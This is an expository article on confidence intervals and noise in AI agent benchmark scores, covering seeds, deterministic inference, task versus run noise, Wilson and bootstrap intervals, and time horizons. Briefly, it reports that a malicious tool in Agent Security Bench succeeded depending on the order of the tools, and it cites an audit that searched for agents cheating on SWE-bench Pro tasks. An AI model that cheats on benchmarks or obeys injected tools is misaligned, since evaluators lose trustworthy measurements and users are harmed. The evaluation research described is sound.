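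Some commercial interfaces accept a seed and others don't. The game-testing study used models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, including GPT-5, and found that none of the interfaces offered a seed option. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent fixed seeds to an OpenAI interface for thousands of completions. These two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can offer several interfaces with different options. Even where an interface accepts a seed, identical text isn't guaranteed. The outputs in the 2025 study still diverged, though only at a small number of token positions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) cautiously describes its seeds as making the sampling "as reproducible as the provider allows".

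### Deterministic inference

Adding the numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch, solves the batch problem. This requires new kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 positions into as many pieces as it needs to keep the processor's cores busy. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so that 1,000 positions always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

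The fixed order slows generation because it sometimes leaves cores idle and the new kernels have had less tuning. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on an ordinary vLLM server, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Developers of serving software soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode in SGLang, another program for serving models. The mode was 34% slower on average with two of its three options for the attention calculation. In one test, 50 trials in the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for a prompt, compared with one in the deterministic mode. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request and calculates the random draws from that seed, so output repeats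 at temperatures above 0 too. At launch it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or setups that split a model's calculations across more than two processors.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still describes the slowdown in SGLang and vLLM as noticeable. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) propose a faster approach in *LLM-42*. Their system generates tokens in the ordinary way, then checks them and regenerates any that don't match the deterministic result. It can limit this check to requests that need identical output, so other requests don't add to the slowdown.

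All of this helps people who run the model themselves, but customers of a hosted service can't choose its kernels, and a seed in their request doesn't change how the server adds numbers. Bounite and Iklassov found that repeated runs on a deterministic server always matched within the same instance (one launch of the server program), but two instances with identical settings could differ on as many as 116 of 397 verdicts. In another of their tests, three agents gave identical verdicts on a second machine.

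Identical runs are most useful for finding causes. If an unchanged repeat gives exactly the same results, an evaluator can change one setting and attribute any difference in the results to that setting. Bounite and Iklassov used this method to discover the influence of a seed that few evaluators know they are using.

### Python's hash seed

Python, the language in which researchers write most agent benchmarks, converts text into numbers called hashes so that it can find the text quickly. To defend against a type of cyberattack, it mixes a new random value into these hashes each time a program starts. As a result, a set, which is a collection with no defined order, may list its items in a different order on each launch. An evaluator can prevent this by setting the variable PYTHONHASHSEED to a fixed value.

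Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *HarnessMinusMinus* with GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated apps. They had registered seeds for their runs, but when they audited 17 launches, they found no record of the hash seed. GAIA2's software uses Python's hashes to order some of the records of completed actions, so another team could set every registered seed to the same value and still get these records in a different order. The agent may then read different input, and the rest of the trial can diverge, as it can after a single differing token.

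*Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), a benchmark on managing energy use in homes, calculates some of its seeds with Python's hash function. The function's output can change between launches, so two launches with the same settings may generate different data.

Bounite and Iklassov measured how much the hash seed matters in Agent Security Bench. The benchmark's software puts the names of the agent's tools and the attacker's tool in a set, then shows them to the agent as a list whose order depends on the hash seed. In one case, the agent played a psychological counsellor and the attacker's tool was called DiagnosisManipulation. The attack failed with a hash seed that put this tool last in the list and succeeded with one that put it first.

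The study tested seven open-weight agents on deterministic servers. Repeating a run with the same hash seed on the same instance never changed a verdict. With a different hash seed, Llama-3.1-8B changed 14.2% of its verdicts on average and 17.0% at most, while the other six agents averaged between 2.3% and 9.5%. Most of Llama's changes cancelled out, so its overall rate of successful attacks varied by only 5 points across five seeds. The hash seed changed verdicts only by changing the order of the tools. No verdict changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order for a case, while 1,313 changed in the 15,331 comparisons where the order differed.

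An evaluator who fixes the hash seed at one value would get the same score from Llama in every run and might report no variation. The 5-point range across seeds would still exist, but the fixed seed would shift the score by the same unknown amount in every run. Running the benchmark several times with random seeds, or with several recorded ones, shows the variation more accurately.

### Lowering the temperature to shrink the interval

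Even if temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical, it might reduce run noise and so narrow the confidence interval. Miller advises against using it for this purpose unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that temperature, because changing the temperature changes the model's behaviour. If users run an agent at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 doesn't measure the agent they use.

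Lowering the temperature to 0 may not make the estimate any more precise either. Miller imagines a true/false test that the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, its chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, with every value between 0 and 1 equally common. The variance of these chances is 1/12, and the randomness of the answers adds another 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is certain to get half of the questions right and the rest wrong. This removes the randomness but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

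With 500 questions and one answer per question, the standard error is 2.2 points at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. Repeating the test at temperature 1 and averaging many answers to each question lowers the standard error towards 1.3 points, because averaging removes the random variation between answers. Repeating the test at temperature 0 doesn't lower it, because every repeat gives the same answers.

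The average score stays at 50% in that example, but it changes in Miller's second one, where the model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half, which raises the score to 75%. The variance between questions grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

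Agents choose thousands of tokens in a trial, so these calculations can't predict how a lower temperature will affect an agent's score. The score could fall, as it did by 11 points for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent. To reduce run noise, an evaluator can keep the temperature that users will have and run more trials per task.

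## Which sources of chance should the interval cover?

Running more trials per task reduces run noise, the variation in the score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. It doesn't reduce task noise, the variation that comes from using these tasks instead of other equally suitable ones. An interval that covers only run noise shows how much the score could change on the same tasks. Most people want to know how far the score could be from the agent's success rate on that kind of work in general, which requires an interval that covers both. Including task noise can make the interval two or three times as wide, but papers use the same ± sign for both kinds of interval.

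### The two parts of the variance

If an agent solves a task with probability p, and each trial scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of one trial is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5, and zero when the agent always or never solves the task. The average of K independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/K.

Tasks also differ in p. If an evaluator draws tasks at random, p varies from draw to draw with a variance of Var(p), and extra trials don't change that. By a standard result called the law of total variance, the two parts add up. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks divides the sum by N:

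Variance of the score = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / N

Here E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks in the population. Miller uses this split. Wang (2025) also uses it in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

With one trial per task, the formula becomes simpler. If m is the average success rate, Var(p) equals E[p²] − m² and E[p(1 − p)] equals m − E[p²], so their sum is m(1 − m). The simple formula that gave 70% ± 4 for 350 successes on 500 tasks uses the same product, so that interval already covers both kinds of noise, even though the agent tried each task only once. But we can't tell from a single run how much of the variance comes from each.

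### An example with 100 tasks

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, a 50% chance on each of another 30 and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 30. The wider population of tasks has the same mix, so the average success rate is 54% in both. If p is the agent's chance of solving a task, the variance between tasks, Var(p), is 0.1104, and the average variance within a task, E[p(1 − p)], is 0.138. They add up to 0.2484, which equals 0.54 × 0.46.

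For one run, the standard error is √(0.2484/100), or 5.0 points, and the 95% interval extends 9.8 points on either side of the score. The table shows the effect of more runs.

| Trials per task | Interval for both kinds of noise | Interval for run noise only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 9.8 points | ± 7.3 points |
| 5 | ± 7.3 points | ± 3.3 points |
| 25 | ± 6.7 points | ± 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | ± 6.5 points | ± 0 points |

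(That 7.3 appears twice is a coincidence.)

Four extra runs narrow the interval that covers both kinds of noise by 2.5 points. Any number of further runs would narrow it by less than one more point, because they would all use the same 100 tasks.

An evaluator with a budget for 500 trials would get a narrower interval, ± 4.4 points, by running each trial on a different task. But new tasks take a lot of work to create. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing, checking and documenting each task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best number of trials per task on a fixed budget. The ratio of run variance to task variance is multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a task to the cost of a trial, and the best number is the square root of the result. In the example above, if a new task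 cost as much as 20 trials, five trials per task would be best, since √(0.138/0.1104 × 20) = 5.

### Why 500 trials aren't 500 tasks

If an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each, the correct interval is ± 7.3 points. Putting all 500 results into the simple formula again gives ± 4.4 points, which is too narrow and would contain the population's success rate in only about 76% of repeated studies.

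The formula assumes that results are independent. Repeated trials on one task are not independent because, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes, they share the task's goal, tools and environment. If the agent fails a task four times, a fifth failure adds little information about how it would do on other tasks.

Pooling the trials also gives the wrong interval for the fixed list of 100 tasks. The pooled interval of ± 4.4 points is too wide because the simple formula counts lasting differences in task difficulty as chance. Run noise alone gives ± 3.3 points.

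Zhou and colleagues measured both errors. They had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times each. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on those 99. The errors were larger than in the 100-task example because the models' pass rates on individual problems were closer to 0% or 100%. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%. These models wrote a single program per attempt, without tools and at a low temperature, so agents may well have more run noise.

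The mistake can be much larger with more trials. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 26 hard questions, and it answered 44.2% correctly. The paper gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of trials, here 1,664, which would give an interval of ± 2.4 points. Their table of results doesn't use that formula and reports an interval of ± 16 points.

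### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of single-trial variance that comes from differences between tasks. It equals Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]). In the 100-task example, it is 0.1104/0.2484, or 0.44.

An ICC of 1 means that the agent always gets the same result on the same task, so repeating tasks adds no information. An ICC of 0 means that every task has the same p, so pooling the trials is correct. In between, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1) × ICC). With five trials per task and an ICC of 0.44, the factor is 1.67, which turns ± 4.4 points into ± 7.3.

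Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on two benchmarks, with 64 trials per question in the main experiments. GAIA's questions have three levels of difficulty and may require web searches, calculations and other tools. Both models in the table could search the web.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
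| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with web search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search. So on most of these tests, more than half of the variance was between questions. The experiments date from October 2025, and newer agents may have different ICCs.

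The ICC alone isn't a reliable measure of an agent's consistency, though Mustahsan and colleagues treat it as one and suggest using it to break ties between agents with similar accuracy.

The ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5 has twice the ICC of GPT-4o, which they interpret as a gain in consistency, but its run variance, E[p(1 − p)], is also higher, at about 0.09 compared with 0.04. With one run on each of the 26 questions, the score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points for GPT-5 and 4 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o fails nearly all of these questions nearly every time, so its results vary little between questions or between runs.

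They also found that the ICC falls as trials accumulate, and they recommend 8 to 16 trials per question, or at least 32 for harder ones. Much of that fall comes from their formula, which estimates Var(p) from the spread of the observed success rates. With few trials, that spread still includes some run noise. If GPT-5's true ICC on level 1 is 0.774, the formula should give 0.797 with two trials, which is the figure they report. The same calculation comes within 0.01 of their two-trial figure in five of the six cases in the table.

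Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the leftover run noise, and they recommend two or three runs. Results on each task also give a more precise estimate of run noise than total scores do. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual tasks.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) defines the ICC differently, as the share of variance between agent configurations on one task. A high value means that a single run distinguishes the configurations well, but it doesn't indicate how much the tasks differ.

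### A fixed list or a wider population?

Researchers disagree about whether the interval should include task noise. Some treat the benchmark as a fixed list of tasks and the score as a measure of performance on that list. Because the tasks were not drawn at random, they count only run noise, and enough runs can make the interval arbitrarily narrow. Miller and Wang treat the tasks as representing a wider population of similar tasks, so the interval must cover both task noise and run noise.

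Wang accepts the fixed list in a few cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of important open problems in mathematics. If an agent proves a famous conjecture, the result matters even though the sample size is one. A fixed list is also the right target for a company that runs the same tests after every update to see whether anything broke, and for anyone who re-runs a published evaluation to check the score.

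For most benchmarks, though, people care about the ability being tested and not about the particular questions. Wang gives the example of a model that answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. It has no run noise, so an interval for the fixed list would have zero width. But across different sets of 100 questions from the same source, its score would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points.

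*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) reports an agent that solved 9 or 10 of 26 programming tasks in each of four runs. Although the scores differed by at most one task, the paper's 95% interval, calculated by resampling tasks, extends from 5.75 to 13.5 tasks, or from 22% to 52%.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, lets evaluators choose, provided they state their choice. It also notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not in the wider population of tasks. Leaving the choice open seems right, because the two sides agree on the mathematics and are answering different questions. But readers of an unlabeled interval will usually want to know about the model's ability, and an interval that leaves out task noise is too narrow for that purpose.

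Neither kind of interval is a forecast of the next score, as *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, warns about its own intervals.

### Are the tasks a random draw?

The case for including task noise assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a population. Hardly any agent benchmark is built this way. SWE-bench, for example, includes only pull requests that came with a suitable test, so it excludes faults that nobody wrote a test for. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems on LeetCode, and they admit that this is "a census of one window rather than a random draw".

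Benchmark makers may also select tasks based on model results. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because every model of the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Removing such tasks makes sense for a benchmark meant to tell strong models apart, but it lowers the scores. Dropping two tasks that an agent always solves from a list of 74 would reduce a score of 34% by almost two points.

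The interval also depends on which population of tasks the score is meant to represent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 21.1% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. Both versions test agents on command-line tasks, but the makers chose harder and more varied ones for version 3.0. No calculation based on the version 2.1 tasks could have predicted the 58-point drop.

Tasks often come in families, too, which makes them less informative than the same number of independent tasks. *NetConfArena* (2026), a network configuration benchmark, generates tasks from templates. A task's template and narrow category accounted for a median of 37.5% of the variance in scores. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on question-answering benchmarks.

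The interval should still include task noise. Leaving it out treats it as zero, which is a worse approximation than treating the tasks as a random sample. But the interval then covers only chance differences between sets of similar tasks drawn in a similar way. It doesn't cover the difference between a benchmark and the work that somebody wants an agent to do.

A fixed list of tasks can still change. In May 2026, the makers of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of its 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026), so even a score that refers only to those tasks needs a version number.

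### What Terminal-Bench's ± covers

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 62.9 ± 2.7 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard when run in the Terminus 2 harness. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this entry and others. Snorkel AI, which worked on the benchmark, describes the leaderboard's intervals as 95% confidence intervals. Wang states that they cover only run noise and calls this incorrect.

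The numbers support Wang's reading. The GitHub user simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, tabulated the raw results, which show 280 successes in 445 trials, or five trials on each of 89 tasks. There are four obvious ways to get a ± from these results:

- Pooling all 445 trials would give a 95% interval of ± 4.5 points, which is too wide.
- One standard error for run noise could be at most 2.3 points, even if every task were equally hard, so 2.7 is impossible.
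- One standard error for both kinds of noise would be 2.7 points only if the ICC were about 0.10. That is implausible, because across all the agents on the leaderboard, 15 tasks had success rates of 22% or less and another 15 had rates of about 92% or more.
- A 95% interval for run noise would be ± 2.7 points if the ICC were about 0.64, which is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found.

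With an ICC of 0.64, Var(p) is about 0.149 and E[p(1 − p)] is about 0.084. For 89 tasks and five trials, the formula then gives a standard error of 4.3 points. The interval for both kinds of noise is therefore about ± 8.5 points, running from 54% to 71% instead of from 60% to 66%. This is an estimate that depends on reading the ± correctly and treats the 89 tasks as independent draws.

Terminal-Bench would need about 870 tasks to get an interval of ± 2.7 points that includes task noise. *MCP-Atlas* has 1,000 tasks and gives one of its scores as 78.2% ± 2.5%. It calculates this interval by resampling tasks, so the interval includes task noise, unlike Terminal-Bench's interval of similar width.

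The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists scores such as 66.1% ± 1.4%, again from five trials per task, without explaining the ±. If the ± were a 95% interval for run noise, the ICC would have to be about 0.90. If it's one standard error, the ICC is about 0.61, close to the estimate for version 2.0. The new figures are therefore probably standard errors, and a reader comparing the two leaderboards could easily think the noise had halved.

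## How is the interval calculated, and when do the usual formulas fail?

For most agent benchmarks, the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from each task's average across its trials, so the interval covers both run noise and task noise. The interval will be wrong if the benchmark is small, if the score is close to 0% or 100%, or if many of the tasks are related. Measures that aren't averages over tasks, such as the cost per solved task, need a different method.

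### The standard procedure

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks five times. It solves 40 tasks every time, 20 tasks four times, 10 tasks twice and 10 tasks once, and it never solves the other 20.

1. Average the trials within each task. This gives 40 values of 1, 20 of 0.8, 10 of 0.4, 10 of 0.2 and 20 of 0. Their mean, 62%, is the score.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the 100 values, which is 0.407, and divide it by √100. The standard error is 4.1 points.
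3. Multiply the standard error by 1.96. The interval is 62% ± 8.0, or 54% to 70%.

Run noise doesn't need a separate term. Luck in the trials pushes the task averages further apart, so their standard deviation already includes it.

The simpler formula, √(success rate × failure rate / number of tasks), is right only when every task's value is 0 or 1. Here it would give ± 9.5 points, which is too wide. Miller found this mistake in the Llama 3 technical report, which applied the formula to tests that award partial credit.

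The calculation must use the number of independent tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 data-analysis tasks containing 2,225 requests, many of which build on earlier answers. It averaged scores within each task, then across tasks. The best model scored 48.45%. Treating its 2,225 results as independent would give an interval of ± 2.1 points, while an interval based on the 68 task averages could be as wide as ± 12 points.

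### Small benchmarks and extreme scores

An agent that solves 60 of 66 tasks scores 90.9%, and the normal formula gives an interval of 84.0% to 97.8%. The upper end is implausible, because an agent with a true success rate of 97.8% would solve 60 tasks or fewer less than 1% of the time. The formula fails here because it uses the standard error at the observed score for every possible true rate, although scores vary less when the true rate is close to 100%. The standard error is 4.5 points for a true rate of 84% and 1.8 points for 97.8%.

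The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, uses the right standard error for each possible rate. It includes every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. Solving for the two ends gives this formula, where p̂ is the observed score, N is the number of tasks and z is 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))) / (1 + z²/N)

This interval is centered on the score the agent would have if it had attempted about four more tasks and solved half of them, which is slightly closer to 50% than its actual score.

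| Tasks solved | Normal formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 of 500 | 66.0% to 74.0% | 65.8% to 73.9% |
| 60 of 66 | 84.0% to 97.8% | 81.6% to 95.8% |
| 66 of 66 | 100% to 100% | 94.5% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 0 of 96 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.8% |

The last row is a real case. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in SWE-bench Pro tasks that agents had passed. They confirmed no cheating in the 96 tasks they compared for GPT-6 Astra. The normal formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never cheats on such tasks, but the Wilson interval extends to 3.8%.

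If an agent's true success rate is 95% and the benchmark has 66 tasks, a 95% interval from the normal formula contains the true rate in only 84% of repeated studies, while the Wilson interval contains it in 95%. Most of the normal interval's misses happen when the agent solves 65 or 66 tasks, because the interval is then too narrow.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, a 2026 comparison of interval formulas, found that the Wilson interval's coverage (how often it contains the true value) was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations. The Clopper-Pearson interval almost always reaches 95% coverage but is somewhat wider.

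Wilson's formula, like the simple one, assumes independent results, so it isn't suitable for pooled trials. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played strategic games repeatedly under the same conditions. Intervals that accounted for the dependence between trials were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

### The case against the normal formula

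The normal formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The theorem doesn't specify how many results are enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results with 3, 200 with 10, 200 with 30 and 200 with 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

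With 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both came close to 95%, even on small benchmarks.

To calculate the Bayesian interval, we first assume that all success rates are equally plausible. After S successes on N tasks, the success rate has a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The interval covers the middle 95% of the area under this curve. For 60 successes on 66 tasks, it runs from 81.5% to 95.7%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

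The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that they require a starting assumption, called a prior. An evaluator who assumed that high scores were likely would get a narrower interval, but others could dispute the assumption. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the neutral prior. When they drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal formula. They also value the Bayesian approach because it extends to related questions and to measures that aren't simple averages.

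Bowyer and colleagues disagree with supporters of the normal formula less than their paper's title suggests. Miller recommends the formula for evaluations with many questions and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula usually works when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks. Their argument is convincing for pass/fail results with one trial per task, where there is little reason not to use the Wilson interval.

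Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations and also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Even a correct interval is too wide to be very informative with so few items. For an agent that passes 19 of 20 tasks, it runs from 76% to 99%.

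### Related tasks

Tasks from the same source are less informative than independent ones, and the clustered standard error corrects for this:

Clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same group. The sum counts every such pair twice, once in each order. A pair increases the error if both scores are above s̄ or both are below it. If the results within groups are unrelated, the pairs cancel out and the correction disappears.

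In 2024, Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. The correction was largest for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error roughly tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

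Agent benchmarks also have groups of related tasks, such as those from each of SWE-bench's 12 code repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that differences between repositories typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance. This share is the intraclass correlation (ICC) between tasks in the same repository, rather than trials on the same task. It multiplies the standard error by the same factor as before, √(1 + (m − 1) × ICC), where m is now the number of tasks per repository, so even a small correlation matters when each repository has many tasks.

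Qiu compared ways to choose 40 of the 500 tasks. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random from the whole benchmark and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two repositories. The score from the two-repository sample was about as precise as a score from 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

For the full benchmark, the correction depends on what the score should represent. If it represents only these 12 projects, it needs no correction for repositories, because the projects are not a sample. If it represents Python projects in general, and the 500 tasks were split evenly between repositories, the correction factor would be about 1.5, and the interval for 350 of 500 tasks would grow from ± 4.0 to about ± 6.2 points. The real split is uneven, which would widen the interval further.

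Clustered methods need many groups because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the sample. Qiu resampled whole repositories to get an interval for 40 tasks. The nominal 95% interval contained the system's score on all 500 tasks 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 53% of the time when they came from two, and never when they came from one. Coverage rose to 94% or 95% when Qiu instead widened the ordinary interval using the correlation estimated from ten other systems' published results. Evaluators of popular benchmarks can often do the same, because other systems' results are already public.

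Some benchmarks don't label related tasks. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray propose a Bayesian model that groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). They tested it on benchmarks that measure resistance to attacks, not on agent tasks.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Cubing a task's observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average. If the true rate is 50%, pass^3 is 12.5%, but the cubed rate from five trials averages 20%, because lucky results raise the cube more than unlucky ones lower it.

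The unbiased method counts combinations. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five trials, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 because every set contains at least one success.

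Averaging these values over tasks gives the benchmark's pass@k or pass^k. The agent that scored 62% in the earlier example has a pass@3 of 75% and a pass^3 of 48%. The standard procedure also works on these per-task estimates and gives intervals of ± 7.7 and ± 8.8 points. If k equals the number of trials, each task either passes or fails, so the Wilson interval applies. The same agent solved 40 of 100 tasks in all five trials, which gives a pass^5 of 40% and an interval of 31% to 50%.

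Correcting for related tasks is harder with these measures. On a set of maths problems made from templates, Qiu's widened intervals for pass@16 contained the true value only 76% to 85% of the time when there were few templates.

### The bootstrap over tasks

Some quantities have no convenient formula for their interval. One is the share of an agent's pass@1 that remains at pass^3, which is 48/62, or 77%, in the example. Another is the cost per solved task, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. Hard tasks often both raise spending and lower the number of successes, so separate intervals for the two don't give an interval for the ratio.

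The bootstrap works the same way for all such measures. From a list of 100 tasks, the computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its trials and costs. The computer calculates the measure for this new list, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) repeats the process 200,000 times for both scores and resource use. The paper's overall score combines three benchmarks, and each is resampled separately to keep their weights fixed.

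The bootstrap should resample only the tasks, not the trials within each task, because the differences between task averages already include run noise. In the previous section's 100-task benchmark, with five trials per task, resampling the trials too would make the interval about 8% too wide.

For a plain average, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary. On small benchmarks, Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly all tests, and strongly advises against using them for fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap also only resamples observed results, so when a model fails every task, the interval is always 0% to 0%. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of using medical software, reports this interval for several models that completed none of its 216 tasks, and concludes that they fail "regardless of sampling variation". The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 1.7%, which allows for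 a low but nonzero success rate.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR (2026) measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing. Task length means the time a skilled person needs. METR had about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each agent usually attempted every task eight times. METR then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

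Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

METR estimates the horizon from a fitted curve rather than an average, so it uses a bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within families, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families accounts for similarities among their tasks. The intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, that would mean roughly 6 to 24 hours.

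This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the results had improved. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the effect might be from zero to 60%. Most alternative analyses gave results inside the original intervals, mainly because those intervals are wide.

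Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether the curve has the right shape. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and an interval in minutes or hours doesn't show this difference.

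The bootstrap also can't make up for missing tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Results more variable than coin flips

Researchers who compare many agents often fit a Rasch model, which assigns each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. The difference between the two determines the agent's chance of success on that task. If the model were exactly right, repeated trials would be independent with the same chance of success, and the number of successes would follow a binomial distribution.

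In real results, a task's runs all succeed or all fail more often than the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of success for each of many tasks, and each task is run five times. If every task's true chance were 50%, only 1 task in 16 would have five successes or five failures. If the true chances were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, still averaging 50%, 1 task in 3 would.

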